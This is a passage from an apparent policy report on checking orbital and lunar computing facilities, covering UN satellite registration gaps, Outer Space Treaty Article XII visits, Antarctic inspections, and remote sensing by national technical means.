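Launches rose much faster. The Satellite Industry Association, a trade group, counted 4,434 satellites launched in 2025, 65 percent more than in 2024, according to *Record Launches and Broadband Growth Propel Global Space Economy to $429 Billion* (2026). A news summary, *Record number of objects launched into space last year* (2026), cites UN data for a similar figure of about 4,510 objects. Registrations in 2025 equaled about 59 percent of the trade group's count, but some were for satellites launched in earlier years, so this figure is not the share of 2025's satellites that states registered.

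By a rough estimate, delay could account for a little under half of the shortfall. At the end of 2024, 2,216 satellites had no entry. Adding the 4,434 launched in 2025 and subtracting the 2,636 registrations gives about 4,000 a year later. If every state eventually registered everything but took five months, as the United States did for its launch of 2 May 2025, about 1,850 satellites would be waiting at any time. At the 2016 launch rate, the same delay would have left about 90 waiting.

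A delay of that length would account for a little under half of the 4,000. The rest may belong to governments that register more slowly, be among the submissions that UNOOSA is processing, or never be registered. UNOOSA's totals do not separate these cases, and the breakdown in *Unregistered Satellites* ends before the large constellations.

The United States lists each satellite in Starlink, the largest constellation, separately in its periodic filings. This keeps the record precise, but a whole group of satellites can be left out if an official overlooks a month. Officials overlooked two months of 2013, which left 21 satellites off the Register. A similar mistake now could leave out hundreds.

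Some satellites in smaller constellations have already gone unregistered in this way. *Unregistered Satellites* lists some of the Lemur-2 satellites, which the American company Spire uses to track ships and weather, and some of Planet Labs' imaging satellites. It also lists 31 small Chinese satellites as accidental omissions, up from six in the earlier table.

When many small satellites launch together, some can go unregistered because trackers cannot tell them apart. American filings appear to draw on the US Space Force's catalog, which names an object only when trackers know which satellite it is. In December 2018 one rocket released 11 American payloads, and trackers followed all 11 but could not match five of them to their names. Such satellites can be left out of the filing even though the government knows they are in orbit. Other states might also use the catalog to check American filings,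 but this is a weaker check because the filings appear to be partly copied from it.

### Vague functions and misleading orbits

Jakhu and colleagues call the requirement to state a satellite's general function the most abused part of the convention. They found that no party had described a satellite as having a military function, although a large number of satellites do. Russia came closest, with entries saying a satellite was for the Ministry of Defence. France honestly described its Elisa satellites, which intercept electronic signals, as "microsatellite d'écoute" (listening microsatellites), though without using the word "military".

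The table compares four satellites from their paper. The reporting dates are those on which the governments sent their notes to the United Nations.

| Satellite | Launched | Reported | Delay | Function in the filing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kwangmyongsong 3-2 (North Korea) | 12 December 2012 | 22 January 2013 | 6 weeks | surveying crops, forests and natural disasters |
| Yaogan 19 (China) | 20 November 2013 | 19 May 2014 | 6 months | remote sensing |
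| Meridian (Russia) | 2 November 2010 | 11 August 2011 | 9 months | assignments for the Ministry of Defence |
| A photographic reconnaissance satellite (United States) | 28 August 2013 | 23 December 2014 | 16 months | practical uses "such as weather or communications" |

North Korea reported fastest, although its launch was the most contested. The Security Council had adopted resolutions against the country's launches, which South Korea or others could have cited to dispute the entry. The UN appears to have recorded it without further inquiry. Jakhu and colleagues doubt that anyone could have had it removed, because the satellite was in orbit and registering it did not make the launch lawful. Russia took longer than China but was more open about the customer. China's description of Yaogan 19 as "remote sensing" was accurate but incomplete. The satellite takes images from orbit, and Jakhu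 and colleagues classify it as military reconnaissance.

The American formula, the wording of code C, was accurate in the same limited way. Jakhu and colleagues want objective international standards for describing a satellite's general function, so that each state no longer decides for itself how much to disclose, but they do not draft those standards.

States have mostly been more reliable about orbits. Jakhu and colleagues examined 6,586 registered satellites and found the required orbital figures for 6,041 of them, or 92 percent. For most of these, the figures agreed very well with published tracking data. Of the 545 satellites without the figures, 156 had left Earth orbit or traveled into deep space, and 81 were in geostationary orbits, which differ so little that states often give only a longitude. The other 308 comprised 237 American satellites, 45 Russian or Soviet ones and 26 from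 other countries. Some of the American satellites had re-entered before the end of the period their filing covered.

Some errors were careless. The orbital figures for a few American military satellites appear to be in nautical miles instead of kilometers, and in at least one case officials seem to have forgotten to subtract the Earth's radius. The United States registered another military satellite, USA 72, 24 years late and without giving its orbit.

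The entry for USA 197 was misleading in a different way. The United States registered it in an orbit between 918 and 36,319 kilometers high. The satellite was in that orbit for a few hours while still attached to its rocket stage, which then carried it to a different orbit and released it. The convention does not specify when the figures must apply, so the entry arguably complied with its wording. Jakhu and colleagues describe this as standard American practice for classified satellites and found no other state doing it. They propose that states give figures for the orbit after separation and, if they give only one set, that it describe the working orbit.

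A state can also misdescribe what an object is. The US catalog lists five secret American satellites as debris, even though observers have seen them maneuver. The United States registered four of them as debris and did not register the fifth. Partly because satellites can be mistaken for debris in this way, Jakhu and colleagues want states to register rocket stages too, and to say whether each object is inert or working. The United States and France already register stages and debris, while Russia registers only payloads.

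States are not always open about the end of a satellite's life either. China destroyed its weather satellite FY-1C in an anti-satellite test in January 2007 and did not tell the United Nations that the satellite was no longer in orbit or that it had left debris. The United States destroyed one of its own satellites in February 2008, reported that it was no longer in orbit and listed some of the debris, but gave no reason.

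### How serious the failures are

When Jakhu and colleagues argue for an international verification system, they write that parties "by and large, do not comply" with the convention. But in the conclusion of the same paper, they call the convention moderately successful, credit most states with a good-faith effort and say that deliberate abuses are few.

Their figures support the milder view of how complete the Register is. States eventually registered more than nine payloads in ten and deliberately omitted 17, or about one in 400. A government can usually find out from the Register who is responsible for an ordinary satellite, at least after a year or two. If the satellite damages another, even a vague or late entry may identify a state that must answer for it.

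The harsher verdict is more convincing for satellites that governments have a reason to hide. The percentage registered counts a student satellite the same as a weapons test, and most registered satellites were never secret. The deliberate omissions are few, but they include the Soviet weapons tests and the American spacecraft disguised as debris, which rival governments would have wanted to know about most. The 94.6 percent also includes USA 197, whose registered orbit was misleading, and the satellites registered under the "weather or communications" formula. A state could register its satellites late and with little information for decades without lowering its percentage.

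Publicity has worked better against omissions than against vague entries. After McDowell published the first edition of his list in the 1990s, Canada and France registered all their missing satellites, Spain and South Korea did the same in 1996, and other countries followed. He does not claim that his list caused these registrations, but outsiders can easily point out a missing satellite, and a government can correct the omission with one more filing.

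Outsiders have also identified military satellites. Amateur observers publish the satellites' orbits, and in 2018 the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, was publishing a database with far more detail than the Register. Even so, the United States was still using the same formula in its entries in January 2025, more than 11 years after the launch of the reconnaissance satellite in the table.

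## Visits to stations on the Moon under Article XII

A registration contains only what a government has chosen to report. Article XII of the Outer Space Treaty lets the treaty's other parties go and look, but only on the Moon and other celestial bodies. It opens "stations, installations, equipment and space vehicles" there to their representatives "on a basis of reciprocity". Visitors must give "reasonable advance notice" so that both sides can consult, take "maximum precautions" over safety and avoid disturbing normal operations.

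States negotiated Article XII in the summer of 1966. The United States and the Soviet Union were both preparing to land people on the Moon, and each submitted a draft treaty in June. A UN subcommittee of 28 states then worked on the drafts in Geneva and New York until September. *The Evolution of the Outer Space Treaty* (Dembling and Arons, 1967) traces the talks through the UN's summary records. Dembling and Arons were NASA lawyers, and they rely largely on the American ambassador's statements to interpret the final text.

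The United States modeled its access article on the Antarctic Treaty of 1959. The article would have opened all areas of celestial bodies, and everything built on them, "at all times" to other states active there. The Soviet draft provided for free access to the regions of celestial bodies but did not mention entering stations. The Soviet delegation accepted the American article on the condition that it drop the reference to all areas and the words "at all times", add reciprocity, and require the two governments to agree on the time of each visit.

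Arthur Goldberg, the American ambassador to the United Nations, objected that the timing changes would frustrate the right of access. The Soviet delegate replied that his country fully accepted open access and that these were merely drafting changes. In the final text the Soviet Union got reciprocity and the removal of "at all times", but not the requirement that the host agree to the date.

### What is open to visitors

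Article XII covers more than crewed bases. A parked rover, a reactor or a lander with a server on board counts as "equipment" or a "space vehicle". The article sets no minimum size and makes no exception for companies, whose governments are responsible for them under Article VI. But the treaty does not define "open", so a host could take it to mean a walk through every room or only a look at the main hall.

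Visitors need not give a reason or claim to suspect a violation. They would most obviously check compliance with Article IV, which bans military bases, weapons tests and military maneuvers on celestial bodies but allows military personnel to do scientific research there.

The right to visit applies only on the Moon and other celestial bodies, not in the rest of outer space. The American draft covered only celestial bodies, while the Soviet draft covered all of outer space. When the United States accepted the wider scope, the access article remained limited to celestial bodies. India's delegate suggested adding outer space because states would one day build platforms there, but according to Dembling and Arons, other delegations do not seem to have taken the idea seriously. In 1960 President Eisenhower had gone further and proposed that the United Nations verify every spacecraft launch.

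As a result, a computer on the Moon is open to visitors, but one in orbit around the Earth or the Moon is not. NASA's Gateway, a canceled station planned for lunar orbit, would not have been open to visitors either.

Article I provides for free access to all areas of celestial bodies, so a crew can cross the open ground between stations without giving notice under Article XII. Article IX still requires the crew to act with "due regard" for other states' interests.

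A visitor also has to know where the station is, which a registration need not state. Article XI, quoted in *SPS International Agreements*, partly addresses this. Parties agree to inform the Secretary-General, the public and scientists of the "nature, conduct, locations and results" of their activities, but only to the greatest extent feasible and practicable. That qualification, taken from the Antarctic Treaty, was a compromise between the United States, which had wanted a duty without exceptions, and the Soviet Union, which had wanted reporting to be voluntary.

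### Who may visit

Article XII does not say who can serve as a representative. Under the Antarctic Treaty, observers must be nationals of the state that appoints them, and that state must give their names to the other parties. Article XII has neither rule, so a government without spacecraft could arguably appoint an ally's astronaut. It is harder to argue that a rover driven from Earth by officials qualifies, because "representatives" normally means people and a host could refuse to treat a machine as one. Robots will nonetheless be the only practical visitors to most sites for years.

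The delegates in Geneva spent more time on reciprocity. They feared, or proposed, several meanings:

- **Mutual interest:** a host that does not want to visit other states' stations need not admit anyone to its own, unless it has agreed to do so.
- **Station owners only:** a state with nothing on the Moon cannot visit, because it has nothing to open in return.
- **Station for station:** if one state has a single station and another has five, the second can close four of them to the first.
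- **Retaliation only:** any state with a right to visit keeps it until it turns away another state's visitors, and the state it turned away may then do the same.

The American delegation stated the last of these interpretations and agreed to the word "reciprocity" on condition that everyone shared it. Goldberg repeated the interpretation to the Senate in 1967. According to Dembling and Arons, the Soviet delegation never gave an adequate definition. They write only that the states had "apparently" reached an understanding.

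The station-for-station reading is hard to reconcile with the article's opening words, "All stations". It is less clear whether a state with no station may visit. The American draft gave access to "States conducting activities on celestial bodies", whereas the final text gives it to "other States Parties to the Treaty", which supports a right for every party. But the American delegate still referred to states active on celestial bodies when he explained reciprocity, so his explanation does not settle the question.

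On balance, the text supports a right to visit for every party, since a state with no station cannot have refused anyone a visit. The dispute would matter a great deal to an agreement on computing. If only station owners could visit, the United States, China and a few partners would check on one another, and more than 100 other parties would have to rely on those states' reports.

### Whether a host may refuse

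By the time the talks moved to New York, most delegations accepted that a badly timed visit could kill someone. Japan wanted to keep "at all times" and require visitors to avoid disruption. Italy wanted "free, immediate access" unless the timing endangered the crew or the installation. The United States then dropped "at all times" and wrote the second sentence of the article, and the other delegations quickly agreed.

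Goldberg told the Senate that the host's right to notice and consultation was not a veto. He gave practical reasons for departing from the Antarctic model, including the need to protect the oxygen supply and the difficulty of traveling on the surface. The United States did not want a Soviet visit to endanger its astronauts. He also thought surprise visits were less important because it would be "immensely" difficult to do anything forbidden on the Moon without being detected. This was a reasonable view of weapons tests and fortifications in the 1960s, but it does not fit computing, because computers can be put to a different use without any visible change to the building.

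Nelson and Schuman (2026), the latter a retired NASA lawyer, put more weight on the host's power. They write in *Return to the Moon* that Article XII permits the state that installs a station to control access through the notice requirement. The two positions differ less than they appear to. Judging by the drafting history, a host cannot lawfully refuse every visit, but it can ask for a different date, and the treaty does not limit how many times it may do so. No court or inspectorate automatically decides whether a safety reason is genuine.

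A government that meets repeated delays can protest or close its own stations in return. Closing them works only if the government has a station that the host wants to see. A state without one could have a legal right to visit but no way to respond to delays except by protesting.

### The Antarctic Treaty and the Moon Agreement

Article XII was modeled on Article VII of the Antarctic Treaty. Article 15 of the Moon Agreement was a later attempt to strengthen Article XII.

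| | Antarctic Treaty, Article VII | Outer Space Treaty, Article XII | Moon Agreement, Article 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may go | observers from states that take part in the treaty's decisions, 29 in 2023 | representatives of other parties, "on a basis of reciprocity" | any party, alone, with another party's help or through UN procedures |
| Stated purpose | ensuring that states observe the treaty | none | checking that activities are compatible with the agreement |
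| What is open | all areas, stations and equipment, and ships and aircraft while loading or unloading | stations, installations, equipment and vehicles on celestial bodies | the same kinds of facility |
| Timing | any time | after reasonable advance notice | after reasonable advance notice |
| Observation from the air | expressly allowed | not mentioned | not mentioned |
| If doubts remain | negotiation, arbitration or, if all sides agree, the International Court of Justice | no procedure in the article | consultations without delay, which other parties may join, then other peaceful means |

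The Antarctic inspection right is stronger in timing and scope, but fewer states hold it, because it is limited to those that take part in the treaty's decisions, which requires substantial research in Antarctica. Article XII mentions no such requirement.

Article 15 of the Moon Agreement omits reciprocity and states the purpose of visits, which is to let each party assure itself that the others are complying. The agreement counts orbits around the Moon as part of the Moon, so a party could argue that Article 15 also covers a computing satellite in lunar orbit. Article 9 would help visitors plan. According to *Space Solar Power Review* (1992), it requires a state that sets up a station to use only the area it needs, immediately tell the Secretary-General where the station is and what it is for, and report on it every year.

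Some American critics objected that the agreement would widen foreign governments' right to inspect US facilities. Few states have joined it, and none of them has landed its own spacecraft on the Moon. If the United States, Russia and China joined, Article 15 would settle whether states without stations may visit those of others. For now, the article mainly shows that negotiators in the 1970s were able to draft a clearer right than the one in Article XII.

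### What inspectors have found in Antarctica

States have regularly used their right to inspect under the Antarctic Treaty. *Antarctic Monitoring Tools in Action*, published in 2024 by CSIS, an American policy institute, cites the treaty's secretariat for a total of 60 inspections since 1961, the latest in early 2020. The Australian Antarctic Program's *Treaty inspections* adds one from December 2023, for a total of at least 61. The United States has made the most, 17. A single inspection can cover many sites, and the United Kingdom has visited 138 in eight inspections.

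New Zealand made the first inspection under the Antarctic Treaty in 1963, visiting two American stations. The United States followed in 1964 with a tour that included two Soviet stations. Secretary of State Dean Rusk told the American team to bear in mind that every state active in Antarctica had been friendly and cooperative. Herman Phleger, who had led the American negotiators, told the Senate that the visits would provide experience of international inspection at a time when Moscow was resisting it in arms control talks.

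The CSIS paper was written by the leader of an American inspection of three Antarctic stations and two other sites in 2020. The stations were Chinese, Italian and South Korean, and the Chinese one was still under construction. As a courtesy, the team told the stations it was coming about 36 hours before it reached the first one. The inspectors were allowed into every part of each station and found no weapons, military equipment or explosives. Military personnel were present at the Italian and South Korean stations, which the treaty allows for peaceful work. The main concern in the team's report was that an emergency at one of the three stations could draw American staff and supplies away from their planned work, so the report encouraged the Chinese station to communicate more with its two neighbors. The inspectors also urged China to submit a final environmental evaluation, which it did in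 October 2021.

Earlier visits had similar results. Inspectors who visited eight sites in 1995 saw no military activity, arms or prohibited nuclear work, according to a page from the Federation of American Scientists. *Participación argentina en inspecciones antárticas*, by the Argentine diplomat Conde Garrido (2023), describes how inspectors' attention has moved from hidden military activity to waste, fuel and environmental permits. The inspecting state sends its report to the inspected state, which may reply. The other governments then receive the report and discuss it at their next meeting, and the secretariat publishes it. Only the inspected state can decide what to change. In 2021, South Korea reported what it had done about recommendations from the 2019–20 season.

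A long run of clean inspections in Antarctica could mean that states obey the Antarctic Treaty, that inspection deters them from breaking it, or that inspectors miss things. Coverage also has gaps. In 2020, Australian observers made the first ground inspection of Russia's Molodezhnaya station since 1983. The Antarctic Treaty Consultative Meeting's *Report of the Intersessional Contact Group on Inspections in Antarctica* (2017) describes governments' discussion of a list of stations that nobody had inspected since the treaty's environmental protocol took effect in 1998. France pointed to the cost and the shortage of ships and aircraft. Countries have responded by sharing the work. Conde Garrido counts five joint inspections among the 34 made up to 2000, and 11 among the 26 since.

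States have been less reliable about filing reports than about admitting inspectors. CSIS found that only 10 of the 29 states with inspection rights had filed their annual report in each of the previous ten years. China filed none from 2017 to 2022. Inspectors use these reports to decide where to go and what to look for, so poor reports make visits less useful.

Lunar visits would be far more expensive than Antarctic inspections, and visitors could not arrive unannounced. But experience in Antarctica suggests that states can make inspection routine if they start early, visit friends as well as rivals, and publish what they find.

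### No known visit to the Moon

As far as the public record shows, no state has made or requested a visit under Article XII. Only the United States has landed people on the Moon, on six missions between 1969 and 1972, so no other state has had a crew there to make or receive a visit. In November 1969 the Apollo 12 astronauts walked to Surveyor 3, a robotic lander that had arrived in 1967, and brought parts of it back to Earth. Article XII did not apply because both craft were American.

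Giannoni-Crystal (2025), in *The Legality of Defending National Activities on the Moon*, notes that there is no established state practice there and relies instead on public statements and conduct in Earth orbit. Smith's *Artículo XII*, a phrase-by-phrase commentary, has a heading for "analogous" state practice and lists the Antarctic Treaty among its documents.

States have therefore never tested the meaning of reciprocity, the length of reasonable notice or the host's power to delay. The first visit or refusal could strongly influence how governments later read the article. China and the United States both plan bases near the lunar south pole, so the first case may well involve them.

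### Safety zones and the Moon base perimeter

The Artemis Accords are non-binding principles for exploring the Moon, which the United States launched in 2020 and more than 60 countries have signed. Section 11 provides for safety zones, areas in which a state's normal operations or an accident could reasonably cause harmful interference. States are to notify others of such a zone and coordinate with them inside it. The zone should be temporary, and its size should reflect the operation and follow accepted scientific and engineering principles. Signatories also commit to respecting free access to all areas of celestial bodies.

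On 26 May 2026, NASA's Moon base manager, Carlos García-Galán, told a press conference that the agency envisaged a base of "hundreds of square miles". *Can NASA restrict China's access around its Moon Base?*, an article on the popular space news site Starlust, reports that small hopping robots would probably mark the base's perimeter. The area includes Shackleton, a crater at the south pole less than 15 miles across. A circular base of 300 square miles would be almost 20 miles across, wider than the crater. Parts of Shackleton's rim get almost continuous sunlight, and its floor may hold ice. China has chosen the rim as a landing site for its Chang'e 7 spacecraft.

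When a reporter asked NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, whether other countries would be shut out, he said it was important for the United States to get there first. He added that it wanted to be mindful of the Outer Space Treaty and respect other nations' equipment, and that it expected the same in return. He neither made a claim of exclusion nor ruled one out. García-Galán's description of how far the base's equipment might spread was not an announcement of a safety zone of that size.

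Supporters of zones have good physical reasons, since a landing throws dust at high speed, which can damage nearby equipment, and propellant can explode. Article IX already requires a state to consult before an activity that it believes might cause harmful interference, and publishing a zone lets others know where that risk lies. Companies also want protection for their investments. An article carried by 24/7 Space News raises the question of how a company could protect a lunar mine if everyone must be able to enter it.

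The main objection is that a zone could become territory in practice. Nelson and Schuman argue that the treaty forbids states to claim land but protects the infrastructure they build on it, so whoever builds first can hold the ground. They point to an August 2025 remark by NASA's then acting administrator, Sean Duffy, about the best part of the Moon: "We want to get there first and claim that for America." His wording was not part of formal policy when they wrote, but they fear that such remarks will push other states toward territorial strategies of their own.

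China has not signed the Accords. Mingyan Nie, of Nanjing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics, asks who would judge an operation's nature and environment, and which scientific principles would count. Yet he considers the zones essential for avoiding interference, and wants China to negotiate their size, scope and dispute rules with the United States. Both sides can accept small zones around real hazards, but they have no agreed method for deciding when a zone is too large. The Secure World Foundation's *Lunar Policy Handbook* says the existing rules on lunar activity lack specificity and clarity.

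A safety zone cannot cancel the right to visit the stations inside it, because the document that provides for such zones is non-binding and does not change the treaty. The zone could still make visits harder, since visitors might have to negotiate a route and an arrival time. They would also see less from outside the zone. The Moon is small, so on level ground the horizon is about 2.4 kilometers from a standing person. A crew at the edge of a zone 20 miles (32 kilometers) across could not see a low building at the center unless the crew stood on a ridge.

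### Lonestar's data storage payloads

Lonestar Data Holdings, a Florida company that wants to keep backup copies of customers' data on the Moon, has come closest so far to putting a data center there. Its first test, in February 2024, used only software on Odysseus, a lander built by the American company Intuitive Machines. Payload's *Lonestar Data Holdings Performs Data Demo in Cislunar Space* reported that Lonestar sent and received a document for the state of Florida while the lander was still in space. Odysseus then tipped over as it landed.

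The second test used real hardware, a payload called Freedom. According to Data Center Dynamics' *Intuitive Machines IM-2 lander delivered to Cape Canaveral*, it had eight terabytes of storage and one FPGA, a chip whose circuits a user can reconfigure. The payload was not an accelerator, and it had about as much storage as a few laptops. It launched on 26 February 2025 aboard a lander named Athena. Oxford (2025) reported in *Lunar Data Center Demonstrates Success on Journey to the Moon* that the payload worked during the flight. In August, the company said that a test of networking software for links with long delays, which used Freedom's processor, had also succeeded on the way to the Moon. Athena landed on 6 March but came to rest on its side in a crater, and Intuitive Machines ended the mission the next day.

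Article XII did not apply to Freedom while Lonestar was reporting successful tests, because the payload was still in space. On the surface it became "equipment" that any party with a right to visit could go and see. A crew that reached Athena could photograph the lander and identify the payload from its casing. The crew could not read the files without power, and it would have no right to open the casing or take the drive, since the treaty leaves ownership unchanged. Even a visit to a working version would not show whether the drive held Florida's public records or military records.

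### A visit to a computing station

A larger station would give visitors more to look at. Suppose an American company runs an uncrewed computing station near the south pole in the 2030s, powered by a 100-kilowatt reactor like the one NASA wants on the Moon by 2030. China has a crewed base 20 kilometers away. The American government has said the station processes scientific data, and China wants to check.

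If China wrote to the American government proposing a visit in two weeks, that notice would seem reasonable for a crew already on the Moon, although the treaty sets no notice period. A crew coming from Earth would need many months to prepare and about three days to fly there, so the launch plans alone would give the host ample warning.

**Consultation.** The company replies that a cargo lander is due that week and proposes a date ten days later. It also asks the visitors to stay well away from the reactor because of radiation. Both requests are sensible precautions, but the second also keeps the visitors away from the equipment that would best show how much power the station has. China can suspect an ulterior motive but cannot easily prove it.

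**Travel.** The farthest any crew has gone from its lander is about 7.6 kilometers, on Apollo 17 in 1972. Traveling 20 kilometers each way would require a better rover, probably a pressurized one. If the United States had declared a safety zone around the station, the two governments would also have to agree on a route.

Because the station is unoccupied, operators on Earth must unlock it or an American crew must meet the visitors there. In the 2017 Antarctic discussions, Australia warned that unoccupied stations can bring additional risks for inspectors. The company might let the visitors into the building but keep the equipment cabinets shut. China would say that Article XII requires "equipment" to be open, and the United States could answer that opening a cabinet interferes with normal operations.

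If the visitors can see inside the cabinets, they can count the racks, read the labels on the accelerators, and compare the count with the power supply. Nvidia's first 72-accelerator racks for ground data centers each draw about 120 kilowatts, so a 100-kilowatt reactor could run about 60 such accelerators at full speed. If the visitors counted 600, they would know that most were idle or that the station had another source of power.

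They can make a second estimate from the cooling system, because nearly all the electricity a computer uses turns into heat, which the station, like a satellite, must radiate away. The power radiated is *P* = *εσAT*⁴, where *A* is the radiating area, *T* is its temperature in kelvins, *ε* is a measure of how well the surface emits heat (at most 1) and *σ* is a physical constant, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ watts per square meter per kelvin to the fourth power. At 27 degrees Celsius, or 300 kelvins, a surface with an *ε* of 0.9 radiates about 410 watts per square meter. Radiating 100 kilowatts would take about 240 square meters, roughly the area of a tennis court.

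Radiators of that size are hard to hide, and a visitor with a tape measure and an infrared thermometer could estimate the station's power from outside. The estimate would be rough because sunlight and the warm ground add heat, and the reactor has its own, much hotter radiators. The host might also object to the thermometer because Article XII does not mention instruments, though inspection teams in Antarctica routinely take photographs and video.

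A visit would not reveal what the computers were calculating. An accelerator training an AI model looks the same as one processing telescope images, and both can run at full power. Article XII gives visitors no right to read the operating logs, copy files or connect a device to the network. Even if the company showed them a list of jobs, they could not tell whether it was complete.

Advance notice makes this worse. Inspectors in Antarctica can give 36 hours' warning because a station's staff cannot remove a building or a large stock of weapons in that time. But a command from Earth reaches the Moon in just over a second. The company could stop a training run, erase the traces and load an astronomy program before the visitors set out, then resume the run once they had left. Changing the hardware would be much harder, since removing racks from the Moon would take a rocket, which other states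 could track.

China's crew could therefore count the accelerators in the rooms they entered, and estimate how much power the station could use, fairly reliably. China could then publish its count, share it privately with allies or keep it secret, because Article XII does not require a report or give the host a right of reply.

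## Checking from a distance with national technical means

Article XII does not cover satellites in orbit, so a government that doubts how another state has registered a satellite must rely mainly on its own sensors, known as national technical means. From 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union relied on such sensors to verify their nuclear arms agreements. They also agreed on rules to protect the sensors, but space law has no such rules.

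### The 1972 rules

The term "national technical means" comes from the two SALT I agreements, which Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed in Moscow on 26 May 1972. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited defenses against long-range missiles, and the Interim Agreement limited launchers for those missiles. The Soviet Union had long resisted American demands for inspectors on its territory. Gleason (2024), an analyst at The Aerospace Corporation, a nonprofit that advises the US government on space, writes that by 1968 American officials trusted their satellites enough to negotiate without inspectors.

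Neither agreement defined the term. It mainly meant photographic satellites, which both governments still treated as secret. President Carter first publicly acknowledged the American ones in 1978.

Article XII of the *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972) sets three rules, and the Interim Agreement, in a text reproduced by The Aerospace Corporation (2021), repeats them:

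- each party uses its national technical means in a manner consistent with generally recognized principles of international law;
- neither party interferes with the other's national technical means when they operate in that manner;
- neither party uses deliberate concealment measures that impede verification by national technical means.

The first rule covered satellites, which may lawfully pass over any country, but not spy planes that entered another state's airspace. The second would forbid a state from blinding a satellite's camera with a laser. The third did not require either side to change its current practices for construction, assembly, conversion or overhaul, so a state that already assembled missiles indoors could continue to do so.

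Under a similar rule for orbital computing, the exception would still allow companies to assemble satellites indoors and launch them inside a rocket's nose cone, which hides them until they reach space. An operator would break the rule by unfolding a screen in orbit only to hide the size of a solar array.

The ABM Treaty also created a Standing Consultative Commission, where the two governments could raise doubts about compliance and cases of unintended interference. The Soviet Union complained there that shelters over American missile silos blocked its satellites' view. The United States said the shelters protected construction from the weather, and later made them smaller.

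The American physicist Garwin and the Russian physicist Sagdeev credit the ABM Treaty with setting the precedent of accepting these sensors and banning interference with them. But the ban applied only between the two parties, and only to sensors they used to check compliance with that treaty.

### What the space treaties say instead

The Outer Space Treaty and the Registration Convention do not mention national technical means, and neither prohibits a state from interfering with another's sensors or hiding what a satellite looks like. Under Article X of the Outer Space Treaty, a state can ask to observe the flight of another's space objects, but the two states must agree on the arrangements. Article VI of the Registration Convention requires states with tracking equipment to help identify an object, as far as feasible, but only if it has caused damage or may be hazardous, so a state cannot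 use the article merely to learn what a satellite does.

The gap was partly deliberate. *Modern arms control verification for the Outer Space Treaty* (Porteous, 2025) traces it to a secret committee that President Kennedy set up in 1962. Its members unanimously opposed a ban on weapons in space. Defense officials feared that inspectors would expose American spy satellites, and no existing sensor could find a small nuclear warhead in orbit.

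Kennedy rejected the advice and asked what the United States could detect with its own systems. In September 1963 an American diplomat told a Soviet counterpart that Washington would not insist on inspection, and the next month the General Assembly adopted a resolution against placing nuclear weapons in orbit. Its wording became part of Article IV of the Outer Space Treaty.

When the Senate considered the treaty in 1967, officials did not claim that they could fully verify it. General Earle Wheeler, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told the Foreign Relations Committee in March that the United States had to intensify its efforts to detect and verify nuclear weapons in orbit. Senator Strom Thurmond quoted this testimony that November in a speech that the CIA later released from its files as *The Orbital Bombing System* (1967). *Weapon of Mass Destruction*, from Japan's space agency,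 JAXA, reproduces an exchange in which a senator asked Arthur Goldberg, the treaty's American negotiator, about such weapons. Goldberg said that the treaty did not cover observation satellites. The United States could therefore keep flying them, but the treaty gave them no special protection.

The Senate approved the treaty unanimously in April. By November the Defense Secretary, Robert McNamara, suspected that the Soviet Union was developing a weapon that would enter a low orbit and drop out of it before circling the Earth once. American sensors had tracked the tests, but according to a statement held by the LBJ Presidential Library (1967), it was "impossible to be certain of what these Soviet tests represent", and they might have been for a spacecraft designed to return to Earth.

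The Pentagon had considered a better check, Program 922, which would have sent interceptors close to satellites, perhaps with detectors for nuclear material. Porteous writes that the program lost its funding during the Vietnam War and never flew.

### After New START

Later nuclear treaties between Washington and Moscow kept the ban on interference. The last was New START, which took effect in 2011 and limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American nonprofit, lists the ban among the treaty's verification measures, alongside short-notice inspections and regular data exchanges. Russia suspended its participation in 2023.

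New START expired on 5 February 2026. The United States had not answered a Russian offer to keep observing the main limits informally, according to Liang's *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* (2026). The offer covered the numerical limits for one year, without verification, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, so accepting it would not necessarily have preserved the protection for sensors.

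The treaty's expiry in February made sensors more important but left them with less legal protection. *After New START* (2026) points out that the United States must now rely mainly on national technical means, such as satellite images, to assess Russian forces. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits* warns that if an early-warning satellite goes blind, analysts could suspect that an attack is under way. Before the expiry, they could at least assume that blinding the satellite would break a treaty.

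States may still observe one another, since the freedom to use space does not depend on New START. Other law also limits interference to some extent, because the UN Charter restricts the use of force and radio rules forbid harmful interference with other states' signals. But these laws do not generally forbid concealment. A 1974 treaty limiting underground nuclear tests also bans interference, but only with the sensors that check that treaty.

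China was not a party to any of these agreements between Washington and Moscow, so an agreement on orbital computing that included China would have to set out the three rules again. It would also have to say which sensors the rules protect, because the earlier agreements protected sensors used to check missiles, and a satellite that photographs Chinese computing satellites has a different purpose.

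### What sensors can measure

A radar sends out radio pulses and times their return to find an object's distance. The change in the returning signal's frequency, the Doppler shift, gives the object's speed toward or away from the radar. From several such measurements, trackers can calculate the object's orbit and predict its position. If it turns up elsewhere, and air resistance and other natural forces cannot explain the difference, it has probably fired a thruster. Radars and telescopes can therefore detect any satellite large enough to hold a substantial data center and track its orbit and maneuvers.

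The strength of a returning radar signal falls with the fourth power of the range, so a satellite 2,000 kilometers away returns a signal 256 times weaker than it would at 500 kilometers.

Size and shape are harder to measure, but some radars can build an image by combining echoes as a satellite turns relative to them. Before the Chinese space station Tiangong-1 re-entered the atmosphere in 2018, the German research radar TIRA, near Bonn, made images of it that showed its solar panels.

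The smallest detail a telescope can separate is about 1.22 × *λR*/*D*, where *λ* is the wavelength of the light, *R* is the distance and *D* is the width of the telescope's mirror or lens. A telescope 30 centimeters wide on another satellite 100 kilometers away could separate details of about 22 centimeters in visible light. For a telescope on the ground, the atmosphere typically blurs details smaller than two or three meters on a satellite 500 kilometers up, unless the telescope corrects for it. An array of several hundred square meters would still be visible, but its measured area could be quite inaccurate.

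Mass is another clue. Thin air and sunlight push a light, broad satellite off its path more than a small, heavy one, so analysts who know a satellite's size can estimate its mass from how far it is pushed. With an infrared sensor, they could also estimate the heat the satellite gives off.

Private companies now do much of this work. LeoLabs tracks satellites by radar, Slingshot Aerospace tracks them by telescope, and Maxar has used its own satellites to photograph others. Gleason suggests that governments use such firms to build trust, since a company's data can back up what an intelligence agency reports. But all three are American, so a Chinese or Russian official might not regard them as independent.

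### From solar panels to accelerators

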